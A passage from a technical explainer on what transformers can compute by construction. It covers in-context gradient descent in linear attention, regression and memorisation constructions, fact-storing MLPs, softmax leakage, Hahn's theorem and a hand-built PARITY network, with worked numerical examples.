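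*Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes something close to this design in trained models, with a previous-token head in one layer and an induction head in the next. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a test of how close the match is in a replication note to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). The Redwood team took trained two-layer transformers without feed-forward layers and replaced the learned attention scores with idealised ones. Removing a head raises the model's loss, and the team measured how much of that increase the idealised version recovered. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the preceding position recovered 99 per cent. For the induction head, attention to exact matches and to the first token recovered only about 65 per cent, and adding matches of two symbols in a row recovered another 10 percentage points. The learned previous-token head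 is therefore almost exactly the hand-written one, but the learned induction head also depends on patterns that the two matrices above leave out.

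## Proofs by construction: regression, approximation and stored facts

The constructions so far work mostly with symbols, bits and counts, but a transformer can also take arbitrary real vectors as tokens and compute a function of real numbers. Among such functions, theorists have studied regression most, because of its link to *in-context learning*, the ability of language models to pick up a task from examples in their input while their weights stay fixed. If fixed weights can carry out a learning algorithm on those examples, that helps explain the ability.

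### One step of gradient descent in one attention layer

Suppose the input lists $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a query $x_q$, and the network has to predict the matching $y_q$ with a linear model $y = Wx$. Gradient descent starts from some $W_0$ and takes a step of size $\eta$ in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest:

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N \lVert W x_i - y_i\rVert^2, \qquad \Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N (W_0 x_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top .$$

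A single attention head can take this step, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed. Their head uses *linear attention*, which leaves out the softmax and takes the scores themselves as attention weights. These can be negative and need not add up to 1. Each example is one token $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$, and the matrices are

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N}\, I ,$$

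where $P$ is the projection matrix, called $W_O$ above. The score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $x_i \cdot x_j$. The value of token $i$ is $(0,\, W_0 x_i - y_i)$, the current model's error on that example. The head therefore adds to token $j$

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ W_0 x_i - y_i \end{pmatrix} (x_i \cdot x_j) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -\Delta W x_j \end{pmatrix}.$$

The query token starts as $(x_q, -W_0 x_q)$. After the layer, its second part is $-(W_0 + \Delta W)x_q$, and the output layer only has to change the sign.

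Take the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), $W_0 = 0$, $\eta = 0.1$ and the query 3:

| Token | Key | Score with the query | Value | Score × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 3 | −2 | −6 |
| (2, 4) | 2 | 6 | −4 | −24 |

The sum is −30. Multiplying by $\eta/N = 0.05$ gives −1.5, so the prediction is 1.5. Gradient descent gives the same result, because $\Delta W = 0.05\,(1 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 4) = 0.5$ and $0.5 \cdot 3 = 1.5$.

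Both points lie on the line $y = 2x$, so the right answer is 6, and one step moves the prediction a quarter of the way there. Each additional layer takes another step. The first layer also replaces the two examples' targets, 2 and 4, with the remaining errors, 1.5 and 3. A second copy of the layer uses these errors to bring the prediction to 2.625. After $k$ layers the prediction is $6(1 - 0.75^k)$, or about 5.66 for ten layers.

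In real arithmetic, the construction is exact for all real inputs under two conditions. First, the query token must be masked so that it does not serve as a key or value. The mask makes no difference in the first layer if $W_0 = 0$, because the query's value is then zero, but without it the second layer in the example would return 1.95 instead of 2.625. Second, the weights must match the number of examples $N$, because the matrix $P$ contains $1/N$. If $P$ stays fixed while the number of examples doubles, the step size doubles too.

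### The comparison with trained weights

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a linear attention layer to see whether it would learn these weights. Each task had ten examples, each with ten input coordinates and one output. For each task, the team drew a new target vector from a normal distribution and drew the inputs uniformly from −1 to 1. The hand-set layer used the step size that worked best over 10,000 tasks.

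On 10,000 fresh tasks, the trained and constructed layers had the same loss and almost identical predictions. Only the products $W_K^\top W_Q$ and $P W_V$ affect the output, and scaling one up while scaling the other down by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. After the team corrected for this factor, the trained products looked like the constructed ones, and a network that averaged the two had the same loss as either.

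The layers also failed in the same way. Their losses rose together when the team enlarged the inputs or the target vector beyond the training range. Either layer diverged when applied repeatedly, but when the team reduced each update to 75 per cent of its size, both losses fell steadily for 50 steps. Agreement in the weights is much stronger evidence than agreement in the predictions.

With more layers, training found something better than plain gradient descent. Two layers with shared weights matched a variant that the team called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step:

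$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^\top)\,x_j ,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the example inputs. This makes the error surface more evenly curved, so that each step achieves more. The hand-set version needs only small changes: an identity block in the upper left of $W_V$ and $-\gamma I$ in the corresponding block of $P$. Von Oswald and colleagues could again average the hand-set and trained weights without loss. Five layers with separate weights also behaved like GD++ once the team had tuned $\eta$ and $\gamma$ for each layer, but averaging the weights now raised the loss. For these deeper models, the evidence is mostly about behaviour.

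The match also depends on a convenient input format, with $x_i$ and $y_i$ in one token. If they arrive as separate tokens, an earlier layer must combine them. The paper gives matrices for this and states that they work with linear or softmax attention. With softmax they do not work exactly as written, because the wanted token has a score of 1 and the others 0, which gives it a weight of only about 0.12 among 21 tokens. A larger score for the wanted token would reduce the error. A trained two-layer model on separate tokens reached the loss of one gradient step, which fits the idea that its first layer copies and its second learns. The team could train this model only with softmax in the first layer.

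### What changes with softmax

In the same experiments, a single softmax head could not match gradient descent. The worked example shows one reason. Linear attention predicts −1.5 for the query −3, but a softmax head that averages the targets 2 and 4 returns a positive number for every query. No rescaling of its output can give the right sign for both 3 and −3.

Two heads can do better if they use opposite scores and the layer subtracts one result from the other. With scores $\beta x_i x_q$ and $-\beta x_i x_q$, the difference for these two points is

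$$2\tanh(\beta x_q / 2) \approx \beta x_q .$$

This is nearly linear for small $\beta$, but never exactly so for positive $\beta$. Softmax also subtracts averages, so in the limit the pair computes the covariance of $x$ and $y$, while the gradient step uses the mean of their product. The two are equal if the inputs have mean zero. Von Oswald and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in a trained two-head layer, which came much closer to gradient descent than one head did but still did not match it. Layer normalisation also reduced accuracy and agreement with the construction.

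One softmax head is enough to match linear attention on long inputs whose $x_i$ come from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. Weighting each $x$ by $e^{a \cdot x}$ shifts the mean to $\Sigma a$, which is linear in $a$, and linear attention computes the same quantity as the mean of $x(x \cdot a)$. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) uses this to prove that softmax and linear heads have the same predictor in the limit of infinitely many examples. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) compares the training of a softmax layer on finite inputs with that of a linear layer in this limit. Neither result shows that softmax is exact on a few given points.

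Other problems suit softmax better. In classification, the gradient contains the predicted probabilities, which depend nonlinearly on the current weights. According to *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), linear attention can take one gradient step from zero weights, where all predicted probabilities are equal, while softmax transformers can implement a nonlinear (kernel) version of gradient descent with a step size that adapts to the data. In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), the softmax denominator is part of the algorithm, and each layer moves along the gradient divided by the loss. Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* that when the answer depends on a single token at an unknown position, softmax can reach the lowest possible expected error and linear attention cannot.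 Linear attention is therefore useful for implementing one particular algorithm exactly, but it is a poor substitute for attention in general.

### Four operations for longer algorithms

In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) kept the softmax, the GELU activation and layer normalisation. They built four operations, each taking one transformer layer, and chained them into learning algorithms.

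| Operation | What it computes | How the layer does it | Why it is approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| mov | copies entries from an earlier position | a score of $M$ for the wanted position and 0 for the others | softmax leaves some weight elsewhere |
| aff | linear combinations plus a constant | $\mathrm{GELU}(M + x) - M \approx x$ | GELU is only nearly linear at large inputs |
| mul | products of matrices stored in one token | the three-unit GELU product above | higher-order terms remain |
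| div | division by the absolute value of an entry | layer normalisation | the numerator slightly changes the divisor |

Here $M$ is a large constant. Division works because layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation, which the designer can control. To divide 2 by 4, let the vector be $(4M,\, 2,\, -4M-2,\, 0)$. Its mean is zero, and its standard deviation is close to $4M/\sqrt2$. Multiplying the second entry by $M/\sqrt2$ after normalisation then gives a value close to ½, which is 0.4874 for $M = 10$, 0.4987 for $M = 100$ and 0.4999 for $M = 1{,}000$. The other three operations need a similar trick so that normalisation leaves their results unchanged. Two large entries of opposite sign keep the standard deviation almost constant.

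None of the four is exact as built, although the lemma that introduces them states equalities. Larger constants reduce the errors, up to a limit set by the number format. Two hidden units would make the activation step in aff exact, because $\mathrm{GELU}(x) - \mathrm{GELU}(-x) = x$. A gated layer would do the same for mul, and hard attention would make copying exact.

A chain of nine operations performs one gradient step on one example and predicts the answer to the next query. It computes $w^\top x$, subtracts $y$, multiplies the error by $x$, updates $w$, moves the result to the query and takes one more product. This takes a constant number of layers and working space proportional to the input dimension $d$, so a pass through $n$ examples takes a number of layers proportional to $n$.

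The other algorithm is ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ to the squared error and has the closed solution $w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$, with one example in each row of $X$. Inverting a matrix is difficult for a transformer, so the construction uses the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates an inverse when one example arrives:

$$(A + x x^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1} x x^\top A^{-1}}{1 + x^\top A^{-1} x} .$$

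For the two points above and $\lambda = 1$, the inverse starts at 1, falls to ½ after $x = 1$ and to ⅙ after $x = 2$. The sum of the products $x_i y_i$ is 10, so $w = 10/6$ and the prediction for the query 3 is 5. The method reaches the ridge solution after one pass, but it needs working space for a $d \times d$ matrix.

Akyürek and colleagues also trained transformers on regression with eight input coordinates. Models with one layer behaved most like one gradient step, though the match was not close. Models with two to four layers behaved most like ridge regression, and models with eight or more like ordinary least squares. When the team added noise to the data, the models best matched ridge regression with the statistically optimal penalty for that noise.

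It is less clear how the deep models compute their answers. A small network trained to read their internal vectors could recover $X^\top y$ around layer 7 and the solution $w$ around layer 12, the order in which an algorithm of this kind would produce them. But a linear readout did worse, though it would be enough to recover both quantities from the hand-set model, which stores them as plain coordinates. The close match between hand-set and trained matrices therefore applies only to small linear-attention models, and the larger softmax models provide evidence only for a family of algorithms.

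### Approximating, memorising and computing exactly

Regression constructions target one particular function. Other theorems cover nearly every function at once, but promise less about each.

The best known of these proofs is for *universal approximation*. In *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) proved that a transformer with trainable position encodings can approximate, to within any $\epsilon > 0$, any continuous function on a bounded region of $d \times n$ matrices, where $n$ is the fixed number of tokens. The construction uses only two heads of size 1 and four hidden units per layer, and omits layer normalisation.

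The proof cuts the region into small cubes of width $\delta$ and replaces the function by a constant on each. Feed-forward layers round the input to its cube, attention layers give each token a number that identifies the whole sequence, and further feed-forward layers map that number to the output. The attention layers shift tokens upwards by multiples of the differences between them. With $\delta = ¼$ and two tokens of one coordinate each, the sequence (0, ¼) becomes (209, 211.25), while (0, ½) becomes (418, 422.5). The token 0 is now 209 in one context and 418 in the other, so a layer that processes each token separately can give it different outputs. The proof uses hard attention for this construction and then replaces it with softmax, which adds another small error.

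The depth is of order $n(1/\delta)^{dn}$. For $n = 10$ tokens with $d = 10$ coordinates each and cubes of width $\delta = 0.1$, the factor $(1/\delta)^{dn}$ is $10^{100}$. Yun and colleagues argue that such growth is unavoidable in the worst case, because an arbitrary continuous function can take an independent value on every cube.

*Memorisation* requires exact answers, but only on a given list of inputs. In *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) proved that about $\sqrt N$ parameters are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors, to assign arbitrary labels to $N$ sequences. They assumed that $d$ is not too large and that distinct token vectors are at least a minimum distance apart. Their network is 14 units wide and has one attention layer. First, a feed-forward network maps each token to a number, chosen so that different sequences have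 different averages. The attention layer only computes the average, and a deep feed-forward network then turns it into the label. An earlier construction by Kim and colleagues (2023) needed $2n$ attention layers. If every token needs its own label, the number of parameters rises to about $\sqrt{nN}$. Kajitsuka and Sato proved this optimal for hard attention, but it is not known whether softmax attention would need fewer.

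The construction uses few parameters, but each one needs about $\sqrt N$ bits of precision. Memorising a million sequences therefore takes roughly a thousand parameters of a thousand bits each, again ignoring logarithmic factors. This total of about $N$ bits is the minimum, because $N$ yes-or-no labels can form $2^N$ different patterns. With 16-bit or 32-bit parameters, the parameter count would have to grow in proportion to $N$.

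| Guarantee | Inputs covered | Error on them | Size of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal approximation | a bounded region, at a fixed length | average below a chosen $\epsilon$ | grows as $\epsilon$ shrinks |
| Memorisation | $N$ listed sequences | none | grows with $N$ |
| Exact realisation | every allowed input | none | depends on the function |

Being able to approximate a function to any accuracy does not imply being able to compute it exactly, because each $\epsilon$ may need a different network. For example, the softmax copying head needs a larger $c$ as $\epsilon$ gets smaller.

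The theorem also does not guarantee a small error at every input. Yun and colleagues measure error by an integral over the whole region, so a network can meet the bound and still be badly wrong on a small part of it. Their construction without position encodings outputs zero whenever two tokens fall into the same cube, whatever the target is there. This has little effect on the integral if the cubes are small, but repeated tokens are common in text. A vocabulary also supplies only finitely many token vectors, and a finite set of points has zero volume, so the bound alone does not limit the error on a language model's actual inputs. If the error were below one half at every allowed input, rounding would make a yes-or-no answer exact, but that stronger error bound requires a separate proof.

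Memorisation fails differently, as a small example with parity shows. Suppose the list contains the strings 1000, 1100 and 1111, with labels 1, 0 and 0 for odd and even numbers of 1s. Uniform attention finds the fraction $s$ of 1s, and a feed-forward layer computes

$$f(s) = 2 - 4s + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s - \tfrac12).$$

All three labels are exactly right. But 1110 gets 0 although it has an odd number of 1s, and 0000 gets 2, which is not a valid label. Memorisation covers a whole domain only if every input in it is listed. There are $2^n$ bit strings of length $n$, so memorising all of them requires about $2^{n/2}$ parameters by the bound above, and still does not cover strings of length $n+1$.

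### Storing facts in a feed-forward layer

Some target functions are finite tables with no underlying rule, such as a list of countries and their capitals, so a network has to memorise them. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to compute the weights of a feed-forward layer that stores such a table. Each key (a country) and each value (a capital) has a given vector of length $d$. The layer stores a fact if its output for the key has a larger dot product with the right value's vector than with any other value's vector. In the terms used earlier, the right value only has to be the highest-scoring output.

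The core of the method is a gated layer that assigns an arbitrary number to each key. Its simplest case has keys of the form $\mathbf e_i - \mathbf e_j$, with 1 in place $i$ and −1 in place $j$. To output a chosen number $h(i,j)$, set

$$f(x) = \sum_p \mathrm{ReLU}(x_p)\,(Ax)_p, \qquad A_{pq} = -h(p,q) \ \text{ for } p \ne q, \qquad A_{pp} = 0 .$$

The ReLU outputs 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere, so the result is $A_{ii} - A_{ij} = h(i,j)$. For general keys, the designer fills the gate matrix with random numbers and finds $A$ by solving a linear system with one equation per fact. A solution exists for almost all sets of keys if $A$ has at least as many adjustable entries as there are facts.

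Producing all $d$ coordinates of the output this way would take about $2d$ parameters per fact. Dugan and colleagues instead give each value a short random code of length $m$, let the gated layer output the code, and expand it to length $d$ with one more matrix. Random codes work here, as in the almost-orthogonal look-up, because a few coordinates are enough to keep many vectors apart. The random choice succeeds with probability above two thirds, so the designer may have to draw again.

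The necessary length $m$ depends on how easily the values can be told apart. If two values have the vectors (1, 0) and (2, 0), for example, outputting (1, 0) selects the wrong one, since the scores are 1 and 2. The output (−1, 0) selects the right one, with scores of −1 and −2. The paper measures the worst such margin, under the best choice of outputs, by a number $\rho$. For $K$ keys and $V$ values, the parameter counts are as follows, up to constant factors:

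| Method | Parameters | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound with a fixed number of bits per parameter | $K \log V$ | none |
| One hidden unit per key | $dK$ | keys in general position, $\rho > 0$ |
| Nichani and colleagues, 2024 | $K \log^{12} V$ | keys and values spread evenly over a sphere |
| Dugan and colleagues | $K \log V / \rho^2$ | keys in general position, $\rho > 0$ |

The lower bound holds because there are $V^K$ possible tables. The new construction reaches it whenever $\rho$ stays above a fixed positive number. In experiments, it needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the 2024 construction. Layers trained by gradient descent needed about 20 times fewer than the new construction, although their size grew at the same rate. Training both parts of the two-part design shrank this gap to about a factor of 4. The design therefore accounts for how storage grows, and most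 of the remaining inefficiency comes from the closed-form weights.

For whole transformers, *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) found that the number of random facts a trained model can store grows substantially faster than its parameter count, whereas earlier experiments reported proportional growth. This cannot continue indefinitely at fixed precision, because the total number of bits grows only in proportion to the parameter count.

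A stored table is useful only if the rest of the network can query it. Dugan and colleagues froze a constructed layer inside a one-layer transformer and trained the remaining weights to find a key among irrelevant tokens and output its value. This worked after several changes to the architecture, including removing the residual connections and fixing the attention layer's value and output matrices to the identity. They could then replace the layer with one that stored different facts. In a synthetic language task, the transformer gave the new answers with more than 99 per cent accuracy, while its loss on other tokens rose by about 3 per cent. But when layers packed in more facts, their outputs changed more sharply with small changes in the input, and the transformers retrieved a smaller share of the stored facts.

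## Why softmax attention cannot select exactly

The look-ups and the induction head above use hard attention to select one position. Softmax can only approximate this, because it gives every visible position some weight. Only a mask can reduce a weight to exactly zero, and a mask doesn't depend on what the string contains.

### How much leaks

Suppose one position has the highest score and every other score is lower by at least $\gamma$. If the winner contributes $e^s$ to the softmax denominator, each of the other $n-1$ positions contributes at most $e^{s-\gamma}$. Their combined share of the attention is therefore at most $(n-1)e^{-\gamma}$. Softmax takes this share from the winner and gives it to the others, so the changes in the weights add up to twice as much:

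$$\sum_j \big|\alpha_j^{\text{hard}} - \alpha_j^{\text{soft}}\big| \;\le\; 2(n-1)e^{-\gamma} \;<\; 2n e^{-\gamma}.$$

If no value is larger than $v_{\max}$ in size, the output of the head is off by at most $2ne^{-\gamma}v_{\max}$.

In the *Cookbook*, Yang and colleagues use this bound to decide how much to enlarge the scores. Suppose the head retrieves a bit from a string of at most $N$ symbols, and its output should be within ¼ of the right value. Multiplying the query matrix by a factor $\lambda$ turns the gap into $\lambda\gamma$, so the designer needs $2Ne^{-\lambda\gamma} \le ¼$, which gives

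$$\lambda = \frac{\log(8N)}{\gamma}.$$

The factor grows slowly. For a gap of 1 it is about 9.0 for a thousand positions and 15.9 for a million.

The quadratic look-up of address 3 gave the scores 5, 8, 9 and 8. Here $N = 4$ and $\gamma = 1$, so $\lambda = \log 32 \approx 3.47$:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Attention weight | 0.010 | 0.210 | 0.570 | 0.210 |
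| Score × 3.47 | 17.3 | 27.7 | 31.2 | 27.7 |
| Attention weight after scaling | 0.000001 | 0.029 | 0.941 | 0.029 |

If position 3 holds a 0 and the others hold 1s, scaling reduces the output from 0.430 to 0.059. This is well below the guaranteed limit of ¼, partly because position 1's score is further below the highest score than the bound requires.

Quadratic position codes have a greater advantage over one-hot codes in long strings. With one-hot codes, all the wrong positions have the same score, so if the right position scores 1 higher, it gets a weight of only 0.0027 among a thousand positions. With quadratic codes, scores fall increasingly fast on both sides of the address, and the right position's weight stays above 0.56 at every length, even without scaling. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Strobl and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result. If the score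 drops by at least $\gamma$ for each step away from the highest-scoring position, the error is at most $4e^{-\gamma}v_{\max}$ at any length. For $\gamma = 3$ and values of 0 or 1, this bound is just under 0.2. Tripling the query therefore keeps a quadratic look-up within ¼ of the right bit at every length, but the position encoding must contain $j^2$, which grows without limit.

### Three repairs

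The first repair is to round in a later layer. The ramp

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac14) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac34)$$

sends everything up to ¼ to 0 and everything from ¾ upwards to 1, so it removes the error from the scaled look-up completely. This works well for bits. For numbers with many possible values it becomes expensive, because the rounding function needs a separate linear piece for each value. A ReLU network with $\ell$ layers of width $m$ has at most $(2m)^\ell$ pieces, so rounding to $p$ binary digits requires $(2m)^\ell \ge 2^p$. If $p$ grows like $\log n$ and the depth is fixed, the width has to grow like a power of $n$.

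Another fix relies on finite precision. The designer scales up the scores until the exponentials of all the lower ones round to zero, as in the copying head with $c = 120$. In the usual 32-bit format, this happens once a score is about 104 below the highest. If the highest score exceeds the next by 1, a factor of 128 is convenient, because multiplying by a power of two adds no rounding error in a binary format. The same factor works at every sequence length, provided the scores remain distinct in that format.

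The third repair lets the scores grow with the length of the input. This is often described as lowering the temperature $\tau$, since dividing the scores by a smaller $\tau$ widens every gap. Suppose one position has the highest score, leading the next highest by a constant $\gamma$, and all scores are multiplied by $a\log n$. Each wrong position then gets at most $n^{-a\gamma}$ times the weight of the correct one, so the total leakage is at most $n^{1-a\gamma}$, which goes to zero if $a\gamma > 1$.

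Ties need a larger factor, because the bonus that breaks them is small. To fetch the previous symbol at an odd position, Yang, Strobl and colleagues use the scores

$$6\left(\tfrac12(-1)^j + \tfrac{j}{2n}\right)$$

and the temperature $1/n$, which together give $3n(-1)^j + 3j$. At position 5 of a five-symbol string, the scores are −12, 21, −6, 27 and 0. Position 4 wins by 6 and receives about 99.75 per cent of the attention. In longer strings, the earlier even positions trail by 6, 12, 18 and so on, so the leakage remains about a quarter of one per cent. Instead of changing the temperature, the designer can include $n$ in the position encoding and multiply the query by it.

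With this method, Yang and colleagues can simulate every unique-hard transformer that has masks but no position encoding. Such a transformer computes truth values, so a ramp can remove the error after each step. The basic induction head is one example, with a temperature of $1/n$.

Average-hard attention is more difficult to simulate because its averages can take too many different values to round. Yang and colleagues keep all the other weights and replace hard attention by softmax at a temperature that satisfies

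$$\frac1\tau = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma(n)}\log\frac{n\,x_{\max}(n)}{\gamma(n)}\right),$$

where $\gamma(n)$ is the smallest score gap at length $n$ and $x_{\max}(n)$ is the larger of 1 and the largest input coordinate. This keeps the error below any chosen $1/n^k$. For a gap of $1/n^2$ and inputs of polynomial size, the scores need a factor of order $n^2\log n$. The hidden constant grows exponentially with the number of layers. When Kolaitis and Sengupta write in their 2026 survey that softmax can simulate most variants of hard attention, they accordingly add that this takes position encodings or other techniques.

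### Attention spreads out in long inputs

Without such a repair, a softmax head loses its focus as the input grows. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved this for any head whose scores stay between two fixed numbers. If $\delta$ is the difference between those numbers, every attention weight satisfies

$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n} \le \alpha_j \le \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}.$$

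All the weights therefore shrink in proportion to $1/n$. The condition holds in every layer of a transformer if the input vectors come from a finite set and the temperature is fixed.

The text length at which this matters depends on $\delta$. On a text of about 4,000 tokens, the team measured the spread of scores in each head of the language model Gemma 2B. The average was 5.69 and the maximum 14.78. A head with the average spread can put at most about 7 per cent of its attention on one of 4,000 tokens, but a head with the maximum spread can put 99.8 per cent there. The sharpest heads would have to spread out their attention only on texts of millions of tokens.

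Veličković and colleagues also trained a network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6 per cent for 16 items, 53.8 per cent for 1,024 and 12.4 per cent for 16,384. Accuracy falls partly because of leakage and partly because the trained head sometimes gives the wrong item the highest score in large sets, an error that hard attention would make worse. The team tried lowering the temperature according to how spread out the attention was, which raised the accuracy to 57.7 per cent for 1,024 items and 14.0 per cent for 16,384. They call this an ad hoc measure and say their theorem still applies.

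Scaling the scores by $\log n$ avoids this limit, because the scores are no longer bounded. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022), Chiang and Cholak tested this on FIRST, the task of deciding whether a string begins with a 1. Ordinary transformers trained on strings of length 10 did hardly better than guessing at length 1,000. With scores multiplied by $\log n$, the models reached perfect accuracy at length 1,000 for every training length tested. In English–Vietnamese translation, the same change raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 11.4 to 12.4 when the training sentences were short and the test sentences long. It made no significant difference when the lengths matched. Yang and colleagues note that Ken Nakanishi also found better generalisation to longer inputs in similar experiments in 2025.

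Leakage does no harm if the unwanted values are zero. Chiang and Cholak's hand-set network for FIRST uses a feed-forward layer to give the first position a value of ½ or −½ and all the others 0. The attention head then outputs

$$s = \pm\frac12 \cdot \frac{e^c}{e^c + n - 1}.$$

The sign is right at every length, for any $c$, but the number itself shrinks towards zero.

### Hahn's theorem: one symbol has little influence

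This shrinking is unavoidable under common assumptions, as Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved. The theorem covers softmax transformers with fixed weights, bounded position encodings and *Lipschitz* layers, meaning that a layer's output changes by at most a constant times the change in its input. If one symbol of the input changes, the final vector at any other position changes by at most $C/n$, where $C$ does not depend on $n$. The proof follows the change through the network:

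1. The input vectors are bounded, and each layer keeps them bounded. All attention scores therefore lie between $-A$ and $A$ for some constant $A$.
2. No position can then receive a weight above $e^{2A}/(n-1)$, for the same reason that attention spreads out.
3. Before the first layer, only the vector at the changed position $i$ differs.
4. Suppose that, after some layer, position $i$ has changed by at most a constant and every other position by at most order $1/n$. In the next layer, a head at another position $j$ is affected in three ways. The value at $i$ has changed by a constant, but has a weight of order $1/n$. The other values have changed by order $1/n$, and their weights add up to at most 1. The attention weights have also shifted, by a total of order $1/n$. The head's output therefore changes by order $1/n$.
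5. The feed-forward layer multiplies this change by at most a constant. The number of layers is fixed, so all these constants combine into one constant $C$.

Hahn's written inequality leaves out the shift in the attention weights, but including it does not alter the order of the result.

The constant can be very large, so the theorem may have no visible effect on short strings. In the copying head with $c = 5$, flipping the wanted bit changes the output by $e^5/(e^5+n-1)$. This is 0.98 at length 4, 0.50 at length 149 and 0.015 at length 10,000.

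Each way of keeping a symbol's influence large breaks one of the assumptions. A factor of $\log n$ or $n$ makes the scores depend on $n$ as well as on the fixed weights, and an encoding that contains $j^2$ is not bounded. Rounding in a number format is not Lipschitz because it is discontinuous. A ReLU ramp is Lipschitz, so with fixed weights it cannot avoid the theorem's limit and works only up to some maximum length, unless another method has already kept its inputs apart.

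The theorem limits how well a network can recognize PARITY, the set of bit strings with an odd number of 1s. (Hahn uses an even number, which doesn't affect the argument.) We can pair each string with the one that differs from it only in the first bit, so that exactly one string in each pair is in PARITY. By the theorem, the network's outputs for the two strings differ by at most $C/n$, so when the strings are long it gives both almost the same probability $p$ of being in PARITY. Its loss is about $-\log_2 p$ on the string in PARITY and $-\log_2(1-p)$ on the other. The average of the two is smallest at $p = 1/2$, where it is 1 bit, the same as for random guessing. As $n$ grows, the average loss over all strings of length $n$ therefore cannot stay below 1 bit by any fixed margin.

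### A network that computes PARITY

Chiang and Cholak's two-layer network, mentioned in the first section, nevertheless classifies every string correctly. Its vectors have nine coordinates. The string starts with a special symbol at position 0, where the network gives its answer. The length $n$ includes this symbol. The encoding of position $i$ contains $i/n$ and $(-1)^i$. Let $k$ be the number of 1s.

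1. The first attention layer averages over all positions. The average of the marker for 1s is $k/n$, and the average of the marker for the special symbol is $1/n$.
2. The first feed-forward layer compares every position $i$ with $k$ by computing
$$\frac1n\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(k-i-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(k-i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(k-i+1)\big).$$
This is $1/n$ at position $k$ and 0 everywhere else. The layer works directly with $k/n$, $i/n$ and $1/n$, so its weights do not depend on $n$.
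3. The second attention layer finds out whether the marked position is odd or even. One head gives odd positions the score $c$ and even positions $-c$, and the other head does the reverse. The layer subtracts the second head's average of the marks from the first head's average.

The result $s$ is positive if $k$ is odd and negative if $k$ is even. For even $n$, the two heads give

$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2}.$$

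For odd $n$ the formula is longer, but the sign is still right. For the string 101 with $c = 1$, we have $n = 4$ and $k = 2$, and the mark is ¼ at position 2. The head that prefers odd positions gives position 2 a weight of 0.060, and the other head gives it 0.440, so $s = ¼(0.060 - 0.440) = -0.095$ and the network correctly answers "even".

An output layer turns $s$ into the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$ of "odd". Chiang and Cholak ran the network on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, and it made no mistakes. But its confidence falls faster than Hahn's theorem requires, since $s$ shrinks as $1/n^2$. Increasing $c$ barely helps, because $\tanh c$ never exceeds 1. A larger output weight helps only up to some string length.

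Layer normalisation can restore the confidence. Chiang and Cholak first store every coordinate together with its negative. The mean is then always zero, so normalisation can only rescale the vectors, and this network gives the right sign at any positive scale. They then add a layer that clears everything except $s$ and $-s$. If the vector has $d$ coordinates, its standard deviation is $|s|\sqrt{2/d}$, and dividing by it gives

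$$\mathrm{LN}(s, -s, 0, \dots, 0) = \big(\pm\sqrt{d/2},\ \mp\sqrt{d/2},\ 0, \dots, 0\big).$$

The first coordinate now has a fixed size, however small $s$ was, and keeps its sign. A suitable final output weight then makes the loss as small as desired at every length. Chiang and Cholak prove that the same added layer works for any transformer that uses this kind of normalisation and classifies all strings correctly.

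This requires the constant $\varepsilon$ in the denominator to be exactly zero, but standard software uses a small positive number. The following table shows the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer when it applies one normalisation with $d = 18$ to the values of $s$ above, with $c = 1$ and an output weight of 1.

| $n$ | Size of $s$ | No normalisation | $\varepsilon = 0$ | $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ |
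|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.095 | 0.524 | 0.953 | 0.952 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.504 | 0.953 | 0.927 |
| 100 | 0.00015 | 0.50004 | 0.953 | 0.512 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000015 | 0.5000004 | 0.953 | 0.5001 |

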